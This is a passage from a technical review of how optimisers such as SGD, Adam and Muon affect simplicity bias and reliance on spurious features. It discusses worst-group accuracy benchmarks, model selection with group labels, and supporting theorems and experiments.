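| 1,000 agreeing, 10 conflicting | average accuracy | 98.0% | 97.0% | S |
| 1,000 agreeing, 10 conflicting | worst-group accuracy | 1% | 97% | C |
| 1,000 agreeing, 50 conflicting | average accuracy | 94.3% | 97.0% | C |

Model C has the higher average accuracy once there are at least 21 conflicting examples. It has the higher worst-group accuracy with far fewer, but measuring that requires someone to label which examples conflict. All four rows compare the same two networks, so the optimiser does not cause the change.

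A simple feature is often easier to identify, so examples on which the two features agree slightly favour the model that uses the simple one. If both models identified their features equally well, these examples would favour neither.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when the group is small. Sagawa and colleagues held out a fifth of the original Waterbirds training photographs for validation. If this validation set had kept the training set's imbalance, it would have had about 14 images of waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 80% on them would have had a standard error of about 11 points. They instead placed half of the validation birds of each type on land backgrounds and half on water backgrounds. This gave about ten times as many images of waterbirds on land and cut the standard error to between 3 and 4 points. They warn that tuning would be harder with a skewed validation set, which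 is what most practitioners would have.

### Tuning on worst-group accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues tested how well ordinary training performs when its settings are selected this way. For each method, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, ran each one five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had reached only 63.7% and 47.8% in a narrower search, with three weight decay strengths and a fixed batch size of 128.

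No single setting accounts for the gain. The best Waterbirds run used batches of 4, weight decay of 0.001 and about 257 passes through the data. The best CelebA run used batches of 128, weight decay of 0.1 and about 40 passes. Both used a learning rate of 0.0001, and the methods were most sensitive to the learning rate. Neither run stopped very early, which is consistent with the poor results of ordinary training after one pass.

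Idrissi and colleagues then removed the group labels or the regularisation. The table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity). "Weak regularisation" means weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping.

| Method | Full search | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
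| Equal-sized groups | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Ordinary training lost 15.6 points without group labels for selection, and 9.4 points without stronger weight decay and early stopping. Ordinary training with group labels for selection also beat group DRO without them, even though group DRO used a group label for every training example. Training on equal-sized groups barely needed regularisation, which is consistent with the maximum-margin argument.

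Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) studied model selection when the test images come from a domain absent from training, such as photographs from a different location. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven datasets with 20 random hyperparameter settings per search, and compared three selection rules. The first uses held-out examples pooled from all the training domains. The second leaves out one whole training domain at a time and tests on it. The third, the oracle, uses labelled examples from the test domain.

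The rule for choosing hyperparameters can matter a lot, as it does for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM seeks hidden features for which the same last layer is best in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label differs between domains.

| Selection rule | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
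| Pooled training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM appears to give no benefit when hyperparameters are selected by pooled validation, but it beats ordinary training by almost 12 points when the oracle selects them using test-domain labels. Those labels improved ordinary training by only 6.5 points, so IRM's objective produced better networks than tuning alone, but selection on the training domains did not find them. Across all seven datasets, IRM and ordinary training perform almost equally.

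Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the oracle as a valid benchmark because it requires access to the test domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as more realistic, arguing that practitioners would seldom deploy a model without checking it on some data from that domain. That is a reasonable description of practice, but the test-domain labels are then part of the method, so a fair comparison has to give them to every other method too.

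### What the extra labels contribute

Recent work still relies heavily on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to choose the final network for every method it compares, including methods that train without them. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses fewer, labelling only 3% to 15% of the validation data by group. When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) selects by worst-class accuracy, which cannot detect a spurious feature that harms only a small part of each class.

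Automatic group labels are a risky substitute. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), when an automatic method supplied the group labels for one dataset, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, so using them to select a network was about as good as choosing one at random. The method may have found a different spurious correlation.

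Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses memorisation to find exceptions without group labels. After training, a fixed perturbation of the inputs changes the predictions for memorised exceptions far more often than for other examples. Kumar then changed the training data rather than the optimiser. Rebalancing the data with the exceptions found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

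Idrissi and colleagues' 85.5% shows that SGD with the ordinary loss can produce a network that relies much less on the background than one trained with the usual settings. But their networks were pretrained too, so the result is weak evidence that tuning helps a network learn a complex feature from scratch. Finding the right run also required group labels. A new optimiser tuned on worst-group accuracy needs an SGD baseline tuned with the same labels and the same number of trials. Otherwise, gains from using the labels will look like gains from the optimiser.

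A hyperparameter search may not be the best use of group labels. Izmailov and colleagues refitted only the last layer on group-balanced data and got higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than Idrissi and colleagues got by tuning the whole network.

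## Adam and sign-based updates

Adam changes how fast weights grow relative to one another. Because it divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. This should help a weak feature keep up with a strong one. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove that it does so for one kind of data and report gains on several real and synthetic datasets. However, Adam made no difference on Shah and colleagues' slab data.

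### From Adam to the sign of the gradient

For a weight $w$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for the early steps and then updates the weight:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t + \epsilon}}.$$

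The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If both averaging parameters are zero, then $\hat m_t = g_t$ and $\hat v_t = g_t^2$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the step becomes

$$-\eta\,\frac{g_t}{|g_t|} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

This rule is called sign descent. Adam's first step has this form whatever the averaging parameters are.

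Suppose two weights have gradients of 1.0 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01. SGD moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 0.001, while sign descent moves both by 0.01. Even with equal steps, the features that use these weights may contribute unequally to the output. If the second gradient is smaller because the second feature's inputs are ten times smaller, the same change in the weight has a tenth of the effect on the output. The first feature's contribution then grows 100 times faster than the second's under SGD and 10 times faster under sign descent.

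In the earlier example of gradient starvation, one feature had four times the scale of the other, and the weaker feature had contributed only 0.0084 to the logit margin by the time the stronger one contributed 5. Under sign descent, all the weights grow by the same amount per step, and the weaker feature contributes 1.29 at that point, about a fifth of the total. The network therefore uses both features, but the stronger one still outweighs the weaker one wherever they disagree.

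Random batches reduce this advantage because Adam divides by the size of the noise as well as the signal. Suppose the batches add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both gradients in the first example, and $\beta_2$ is close to 1. Then $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ settles near 1.41 for the first weight and 1.005 for the second. The average steps are $0.71\eta$ and $0.10\eta$, so the first weight again moves faster, by a factor of about seven.

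### Three Gaussian clusters

The theorems in *The Rich and the Simple* concern data in which one coordinate is a linear feature and the other resembles a three-slab. Negative examples form one Gaussian cluster on the first axis. Positive examples form two clusters on the other side of the origin, one above the axis and one below it. In one simulation, the negative cluster is centred at $(-0.375, 0)$ and the positive clusters at $(0.225, 0.3)$ and $(0.225, -0.3)$, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first coordinate alone classifies most examples correctly, but the best boundary uses both coordinates and bends around the negative cluster.

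The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training changes only their incoming weights and leaves each outgoing weight at $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is linear, $-y f(x)$, where $y$ is the label and $f(x)$ is the network's output. The theorems assume infinitely many training examples.

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, every hidden unit ends up aligned with the first axis, so the boundary is a straight line that depends only on the first coordinate. Under sign descent, units with outgoing weight $+1$ end up along the diagonals $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and units with outgoing weight $-1$ end up along $(-1,0)$. Together they produce a bent boundary.

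The difference arises because the two positive clusters lie symmetrically above and below the axis, so they contribute opposite gradients to a unit's second weight. These contributions cancel unless the unit already leans towards one cluster and therefore responds to more examples from that cluster than from the other. The gradient on the second weight is then roughly proportional to how far the unit leans, while the first weight receives a steady gradient.

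With the simulation's values, the gradient formula implies that once a unit points close to the first axis, its first weight grows in proportion to $t$ and its second only as $t^{0.14}$. Ten times more training makes the first weight ten times larger and the second about 1.4 times larger, so the unit turns further towards the axis. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient, so even if a unit leans only slightly away from the axis, its second weight grows as fast as its first. The exception is units with outgoing weight $-1$, where the gradient pushes the second weight back towards zero, so it moves back and forth around zero while the first keeps growing.

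Adding up the units in a very wide network gives the sign-descent boundary

$$3x_1 + |x_2| = 0.$$

In the simulation, a straight boundary at $x_1 = 0$ would misclassify about 0.62% of examples and the bent one about 0.07%. The difference of 0.55 percentage points equals the accuracy gain that Vasudeva and colleagues measured when they trained this network with Adam instead of gradient descent.

### What the theorems assume

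Unlike cross-entropy, the linear loss gives every example its full weight throughout training. Gradient starvation therefore cannot occur in the setting the theorems cover, and gradient descent ignores the second coordinate only because the first weight grows faster. The theorems show that an optimiser can change which features a network uses, but they do not establish whether Adam overcomes gradient starvation.

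The conditions on the clusters are also narrow. Let $\mu$ be the distance of each positive cluster from the first axis and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. According to the full statements in the appendix of *The Rich and the Simple*, the sign-descent theorem requires $\mu/\sigma$ to be between 0.8 and 1.5. A separate theorem proves that the bent boundary is more accurate than the straight one, but it requires a ratio of at least 1.6 when the clusters are round. No dataset satisfies both conditions, so the two theorems together don't prove that sign descent improves accuracy. This is probably a limitation of the proofs, since the simulation used a ratio of 3 and behaved as predicted.

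Gradient descent does learn the second coordinate when the clusters shrink to single points. For this case, Vasudeva and colleagues work out the final direction of every unit in a very wide network. With the clusters in the same proportions as in the simulation, their formulas imply that about 15% of units use the second coordinate under gradient descent and 30% under sign descent. Adam with averaging parameters close to 1 also gives 30%. Without noise, a unit that responds to only one positive point keeps turning towards it, even under gradient descent, and Adam doubles the number of such units.

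Vasudeva and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions, using finite data, cross-entropy and Adam's running averages. Adam's boundary was still the more curved of the two, and its test accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher in experiments with up to 100 input dimensions. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was less curved than with the full dataset, as expected from the calculation with noisy gradients, but it was still more curved than SGD's.

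### A coloured patch and a stacked digit

Vasudeva and colleagues put a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner of 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits. The patch was red on every 0 and green on every 1 or 2. They trained a network with 64 hidden units, starting from very small weights, to tell the 0s from the other digits, and then swapped the patch colours in the test images.

The test accuracies mentioned earlier, 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam, come from this experiment. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images and the Adam network on 84%, so training with Adam produced a less linear function.

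A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, so even SGD did not show extreme simplicity bias here. But if the three digits were equally common, a network could score 66.7% by labelling every image "1 or 2". The SGD result is close enough to 66.7% that overall accuracy doesn't show how well the network recognised digits, though accuracy for each class would.

The MNIST-CIFAR experiment is closer to Shah and colleagues' work. In this version, the photograph always matches the label, but the digit matches in only 95% or 99% of training images. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet from random weights, five times each. The "photograph only" column gives worst-group accuracy with the digit blacked out, and the decoded accuracy is also for the worst group.

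| Network | Digit matches label | Optimiser | Worst-group accuracy | Photograph only | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | SGD | 0.81% | 1.66% | 71.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | Adam | 14.17% | 20.63% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | SGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 60.42% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | Adam | 0.20% | 0.41% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | SGD | 0.24% | 0.00% | 59.25% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | Adam | 9.60% | 18.31% | 82.68% |
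| ResNet-34 | 99% | SGD | 0.16% | 0.00% | 47.60% |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | Adam | 0.08% | 3.32% | 69.11% |

Adam improved the hidden layers' encoding much more consistently than the network's predictions. Decoded accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points in all four comparisons. Worst-group accuracy rose noticeably only when the digit was wrong in 5% of training images, and even then the Adam-trained ResNet-18 misclassified about six in seven images in its worst group. When the digit was right in 99% of training images, networks trained with either optimiser classified by the digit almost every time the features conflicted.

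The SGD baseline may be weak. For this experiment, the paper lists one initial learning rate for each optimiser, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. In Barsbey and colleagues' version of the task, 0.001 was the lowest rate they tried with a ResNet-18, and higher rates gave better accuracy. A higher rate for SGD might therefore have narrowed its gap with Adam.

### Learning the simple feature and then dropping it

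The third test from random weights uses lists of 50 values, each $+1$ or $-1$. A single value serves as the spurious feature and matches the label in 90% of examples. The core feature combines eight other values and always matches it. It is positive when

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_8 \ge 0,$$

so a network has to learn products of several inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 10,000 examples and chose the best of several learning rates for each optimiser. They then refitted the last layer to predict the core feature and measured the correlation between its predictions and that feature. This decoded core correlation was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. The corresponding figure for the spurious feature was 0.78 with SGD and 0.36 with Adam. Test accuracy was 89.58% and 97.87%.

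The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the weights are initialised. The preprint of *The Rich and the Simple* repeats the comparison with four initialisation methods, at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached.

| Initial weights | SGD, core | Adam, core | SGD, spurious | Adam, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Normal, scale 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
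| Normal, scale 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Normal, scale 1 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The headline figures come from the last row, where the gap in core correlation is 0.36, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 in the other rows. SGD is much more sensitive to the initial weights than Adam, so part of the headline gap comes from initial weights that suited SGD poorly. By the end of training, the gaps had widened to between 0.14 and 0.44, because Adam's core correlation rose to about 0.95 while SGD's hardly changed. The gap was also wider for a harder core feature. With nine values instead of eight and PyTorch's default initial weights, the core correlation was 0.23 with SGD and 0.70 with Adam.

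Recordings made during training show that networks trained with either optimiser learned the spurious feature early. Those trained with SGD then gradually learned some of the core feature but retained the spurious one, whereas those trained with Adam learned the core feature and lost much of the spurious one. Adam changed the outcome, but the networks still learned the features in sequence, much like hypothetical network B, which learned the simple feature first but ended up relying on the complex one.

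### Four benchmarks with pretrained networks

Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT transformer on the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. In the main comparison, they searched over learning rate, momentum and weight decay for each optimiser, with batches of 512 or 1,024 examples. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so the search used group labels.

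In a second comparison, they used batches of 128 for images and 32 for text, kept Adam's default averaging parameters, and tried fewer settings. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.35% | 76.04% | 71.95% | 73.44% |
| CelebA | 67.56% | 77.22% | 67.64% | 68.19% |
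| MultiNLI | 65.92% | 71.18% | 54.38% | 67.21% |
| CivilComments | 62.89% | 66.25% | 43.72% | 69.64% |

Adam is ahead in all eight comparisons, but the gains on images are uncertain. On Waterbirds, Adam's lead of less than two points is smaller than the reported spread between runs. On CelebA with large batches, the gain is almost ten points, but Adam's spread is 8.22, and average accuracy fell from 93.74% to 90.89%. With small batches, SGD used preset values on both image datasets, while Adam was tuned over two learning rates and two weight decay strengths.

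The small-batch text results are hard to interpret as evidence about simplicity bias. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also low, at 72.99% against 83.71% for Adam. Adam evidently trained the transformer better overall, which would raise worst-group accuracy even if Adam had no effect on which features the network preferred.

In the large-batch search, the best averaging parameters for Adam were $10^{-8}$ or 0.5, far below the usual 0.9 and 0.999. At $10^{-8}$, Adam is practically sign descent. This supports the idea that equalising the steps helps, and suggests that Adam may help less with its default settings.

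Idrissi and colleagues' tuned SGD reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, both higher than Adam's results here. Their best Waterbirds run used a batch size of 4, which neither of these comparisons included. The two studies' tuned SGD results on Waterbirds differ by 11 points, while Adam and SGD differ by less than two points within the same study.

Fine-tuning results also depend on other details. In a transfer experiment by Ren, final accuracy varied with how long the new last layer was trained alone before the rest of the network was trained with it, even though this later stage was identical. Vasudeva and colleagues don't report decoded accuracy for these four benchmarks, so it is unclear whether Adam changed the pretrained features or only how the last layer used them.

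### Why Adam made no difference on the slabs

Shah and colleagues' experiments with Adam differ from those in *The Rich and the Simple* in several ways at once.

| | Slabs | Coloured patch | MNIST-CIFAR | Lists of 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feature matches label | 100% | 100% | 95% or 99% | 90% |
| Network | two hidden layers of 100 units | one hidden layer of 64 units | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | three layers, 20 units wide |
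| Inputs | randomly rotated | separate pixels | separate pixels | separate values |
| Measurement | simple feature shuffled | patch colour swapped | worst-group and decoded accuracy | decoded correlation |

The reliability of the simple feature matters. On MNIST-CIFAR, almost all of Adam's gain in worst-group accuracy disappeared when the digit's reliability rose from 95% to 99%. At 100%, as on the slabs, there are no exceptions to encourage the network to use the complex feature. But reliability can't be the whole explanation, because Adam also reduced reliance on a coloured patch that always matched the label. The alternative feature was easier in that case, since a linear classifier can separate 0s from 1s and 2s fairly well but cannot use a slab.

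Differences in what was measured could explain much of the disagreement. At 99% reliability, Adam would appear to have no effect if only predictions were tested, but decoded accuracy in the ResNet-18 rose from 60.42% to 71.37%. Shah and colleagues tested only predictions in their Adam experiments. Their networks may have encoded the slabs better with Adam than with SGD, and refitting the last layer would show whether they did.

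The initial weights are a less likely explanation, because Adam's results on the lists of 50 values were similar for all four ways of drawing the weights. Shah and colleagues also found that changing the scale of the initial weights had no effect on the slabs, but they tested this only with SGD. The effect of network size is also uncertain. Both ResNets gave similar results, but no experiment compares the same small network on slabs and on the other data.

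Random rotation may be the most important difference, and *The Rich and the Simple* does not test it. Take the gradient of 1.0 for a strong feature and 0.1 for a weak one, and rotate the inputs by 45 degrees. The gradients on the two new weights are then

$$\frac{1.0-0.1}{\sqrt2} = 0.64 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.0+0.1}{\sqrt2} = 0.78.$$

After the rotation, sign descent moves both weights by the same amount, which is a step of $\sqrt2\,\eta$ along the strong feature and none along the weak one. SGD still moves a tenth as far along the weak feature as along the strong one, because rotating the inputs doesn't change its path in feature space. Sign descent therefore favours the weak feature only before the rotation.

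In 50 dimensions, the outcome varies with the rotation, but averaged over all rotations, the sign step points in the same direction as the gradient. Sign updates to the first layer then no longer systematically favour weak features. Training a network with Adam on the three Gaussian clusters before and after a rotation would show how much the rotation matters.

Adam reduces simplicity bias on some data but does not remove it. The evidence for this reduction is strongest in what the hidden layers encode. Adam's effect on predictions depends on how often the simple feature points to the wrong label, and probably on how the features are arranged across the inputs.

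### When equal steps favour the wrong feature

Sign descent favours any feature spread thinly over many inputs, whether or not it is the core feature. For example, suppose one feature is a patch of 4 inputs whose average values differ by 1 between the classes, and another is a pattern of 100 inputs whose averages differ by 0.2. In the first step of training a linear model, SGD increases each feature's contribution in proportion to the sum of the squared differences, which is 4 for both. Sign descent increases it in proportion to the sum of the absolute differences, which is 4 for the patch and 20 for the wider pattern.

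This helps if the patch is spurious and the wider pattern is a digit, as in the coloured-patch experiment, but it would hurt if the small feature were the object to be recognised and the wide one were its background. Equalising the steps is therefore not the same as favouring complex features. The calculation does not apply directly to convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights across the image.

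Other research has found cases where SGD does better than Adam. *The Rich and the Simple* cites two such studies of how the optimisers compare. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks can generalise better with gradient descent than with Adam on a dataset modelled on images. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) found that Adam can be either more or less robust than gradient descent, depending on whether noise affects the low or high frequencies in the data. Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend Adam in general, because a preference for simple features can improve accuracy when the test data resemble the training data.

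## Muon and updates that treat all directions equally

Adam equalises the step sizes of individual weights, so its effect depends on how the features align with the input coordinates. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and equalises the step sizes along directions in that matrix. In a linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest features first, and Muon removes this ordering. Its effect on robustness depends largely on whether the core feature is the strong one or the weak one.

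### One Muon step

For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient matrix $G_t$, Muon first adds momentum, as SGD does:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t.$$

The singular value decomposition then splits $M_t$ into separate directions:

$$M_t = P\Sigma Q^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i q_i^\top.$$

Each term links an input direction $q_i$ to an output direction $p_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. Muon sets every non-zero singular value to one, which is called orthogonalising the matrix, and takes the step

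$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, PQ^\top.$$

If the singular values are 4 and 1, SGD moves the weights by $4\eta$ along the first direction and $\eta$ along the second. Muon moves them by $\eta$ along both.

Rotating the inputs doesn't change this. If a rotation $R$ turns the gradient into $M_tR^\top$, the Muon step becomes $PQ^\top R^\top$, which is the same step in the new coordinates. Adam lacks this property, which may be why it made no difference on Shah and colleagues' randomly rotated data.

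Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it with Newton–Schulz iterations. In their simplest form, they shrink $M_t$ until no singular value exceeds one and then repeat

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X.$$

This keeps the directions the same and changes each singular value from $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. With repeated iterations, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.33, and passes 0.99 on the eighth. Muon itself uses a polynomial that raises small values faster but brings them less exactly to 1. Theoretical work usually studies spectral gradient descent, which leaves out momentum and uses the exact decomposition.

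### The two-feature example under equal steps

In the earlier linear network, two features had target strengths $s = 4$ and $s = 1$, and the network learned each one through a weight per layer, with learned strength $a = uv$. Under spectral gradient descent with very small steps, both weights grow at a rate of 1 until the feature reaches its target. Starting from almost zero, $u = v = t$, so

$$a(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

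Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues derived this solution in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), and Dragutinović and colleagues proved it again under slightly different assumptions.

| Time $t$ | Strong feature (target 4) | Weak feature (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

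The network finishes learning the weak feature at $t = 1$, when it has learned only a quarter of the strong one. Gradient descent, by contrast, had learned almost none of the weak feature by the time it finished learning the strong one. The loss also has no plateau, because the steps don't shrink near a saddle point.

Adding layers brings the features' finishing times closer together, whereas under gradient descent it moves them further apart. With $L$ layers, a feature finishes at $t = s^{1/L}$, so the two features finish at 4 and 1 with one layer, at 2 and 1 with two, and at 1.41 and 1 with four.

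The last row of the table is the same for Muon and gradient descent, so here Muon changes which features a network uses only if training stops early. Equal steps also amplify noise. Once the network has learned a feature, even a tiny error in its direction produces a full-sized step, and Dragutinović and colleagues saw the feature's learned strength oscillate around its target.

The example only partly represents simplicity bias because each feature predicts a separate part of the output. When two features predict the same two-class label in a linear network, each layer's gradient matrix has only one non-zero singular value. Orthogonalising the matrix changes the length of the step but not its direction, so the step favours the strong feature as much as before. Muon has more than one direction to equalise only if there are several classes or the network has nonlinear hidden units.

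### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the full Muon optimiser on the digit images described earlier, in which the digit and an added pixel each predict every training label. They trained a small convolutional network for 10 passes through the data and tuned the learning rate for each optimiser. The test images either lacked the pixel or had the pixel of a different digit.

With the pixel at its default brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer than the Muon network did. On images where the two features conflicted, the SGD network still followed the digit more often than the pixel at the end of training, and it showed no sign of switching later in a run of 100 passes. The Muon network ended up following the pixel more often. When the pixel was bright enough, however, Muon did better than SGD.

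Only the pixel's brightness changed in the data, so this is good evidence that neither optimiser is better with spurious features in general. Muon helps the network learn weaker features, such as a dim pixel, at a rate closer to that of stronger ones, while SGD first learns the stronger features, such as a bright pixel.

Whether Muon reduced simplicity bias here depends on how simplicity is measured. The dim pixel is the complex feature when simplicity is measured by strength, so Muon reduced the bias by that measure and made the network less robust. But the pixel is the simpler feature when simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces, so by that measure Muon made the bias worse.

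Both networks encoded the digit and the pixel in their last hidden layer, since a linear classifier fitted to that layer could recover both. The optimiser therefore changed how much the predictions depended on each feature. On MNIST-CIFAR, by contrast, Adam's most consistent effect was on what the hidden layers encoded.

The linear theory fits the order of learning in this experiment but doesn't explain the final difference, since both optimisers reach the same strengths in the linear network. Weight decay may have contributed to the difference, because Dragutinović and colleagues used a value of 0.1 for the weights that Muon updated and list none for SGD. Their brightness comparison also uses each run's peak accuracy on images without the pixel, and finding that peak requires such images.

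In another version, only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Networks trained with each optimiser then recognised digits almost perfectly when the pixel was absent. On conflicting images, SGD again did better with dim pixels and worse with bright ones.

### A rule shared by seven domains

The routing task tests whether a network learns that several problems have the same solution. Each of seven input domains represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four perpendicular vectors. The seven output domains all use the same target vector for a given number. Each input domain has its own linear encoder and each output domain has its own linear decoder, but all the data pass through one shared 64-by-64 layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings, two for each input domain.

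Dragutinović and colleagues trained this network on random batches, once with SGD and once with spectral gradient descent, and both versions fitted the training pairings. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for pairings that were not in the training data. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, which is all it needs to represent four numbers. The spectral network had memorised the training pairings separately and did badly on the others, and its shared layer used many more directions.

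Dragutinović and colleagues use an earlier analysis by Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen to explain the difference. A direction in the shared layer that serves many pairings receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows faster than a direction that serves only one. Orthogonalising the gradient removes this advantage. The shared rule is the strongest feature in this task, so the network generalises because of its preference for strong features.

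### Attention heads that learn together

The same paper extends the theory to linear attention. Each training sequence gives example inputs and outputs of a linear function, and the network must apply that function to one more input. The strengths of the features are the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the inputs' covariance matrix. When the sequences are very long, the times to learn a direction are

$$t_{\text{gradient}} \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2\epsilon}, \qquad t_{\text{spectral}} = \lambda^{-1/3},$$

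where $\epsilon$ is the size of the initial weights. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes 16 times longer to start learning the weak direction than the strong one. Spectral gradient descent finishes them at $t = 0.63$ and $t = 1$.

The theorem assumes one head for each direction and tiny initial weights that already line up with the eigenvectors. Gradient descent produces this alignment early in training, but spectral gradient descent does not, so the assumption matters more for the spectral result. In simulations without this assumption, the heads still learned simultaneously. When Dragutinović and colleagues used 20 heads on a problem with two directions, gradient descent activated only as many as the task required, while the orthogonalised updates activated all of them.

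### Skips around a circle

To look for a drawback of this behaviour, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer with ordinary attention to count around a circle of eight numbers. Each sequence has a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training sequences had skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network could therefore have worked out a skip of −2 from the skip of 2 and the two complete forward and backward pairs, 1 with −1 and 3 with −3.

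The transformer had two layers with two heads each and minimised squared error. When trained with SGD, it predicted sequences with a skip of −2, which was missing from training, nearly as well as those with a skip of 2. With Muon, it learned the trained skips but did badly on −2. The results were similar when −1 was the missing skip, and when each layer had three or four heads. The SGD network relied mostly on one head, whereas the Muon network used both heads more equally.

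SGD no longer succeeded when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation (rescaling the values within a layer), or added fully connected layers after the attention layers. It also performed poorly when each head had a rank of 8 or 4 instead of 12. Language models normally combine cross-entropy, normalisation and fully connected layers, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to extrapolate this way in a realistic model.

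Muon's failure was harder to remove. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not help, and neither did four schedules that introduced the skips gradually. Muon also failed with a single head, so learning several heads at once cannot be the whole explanation.

Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip. AdamW did better when Dragutinović and colleagues switched on the transformer's weights gradually, one head at a time, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. This is the most direct evidence that the order of learning matters, because the data, loss and optimiser stayed the same.

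All these experiments finished within minutes on one graphics processor, and Dragutinović and colleagues say they have not answered questions about Muon at larger scale. They also acknowledge the objection that their tasks artificially hide part of the data, but they suspect that the training data of language models may have similar gaps.

### Weak features that are worth learning

Vasudeva, who also led *The Rich and the Simple*, and colleagues argue for Muon using imbalanced data. In their linear model, a class's frequency determines its strength, so gradient descent learns common classes first, while spectral gradient descent learns all classes at the same rate. They prove that spectral gradient descent has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient descent until it has fitted that class. Both methods eventually reach the same solution.

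Under the conditions of the simplified theorem, the proven gap on the rarest class is only about 0.04 at most, while the loss starts at 0.5. A second theorem compares spectral gradient descent with gradient descent whose steps always have length 1. An orthogonalised step along $k$ directions has length $\sqrt{k}$, which is more than three under the theorem's conditions, so part of the proven advantage may come from longer steps.

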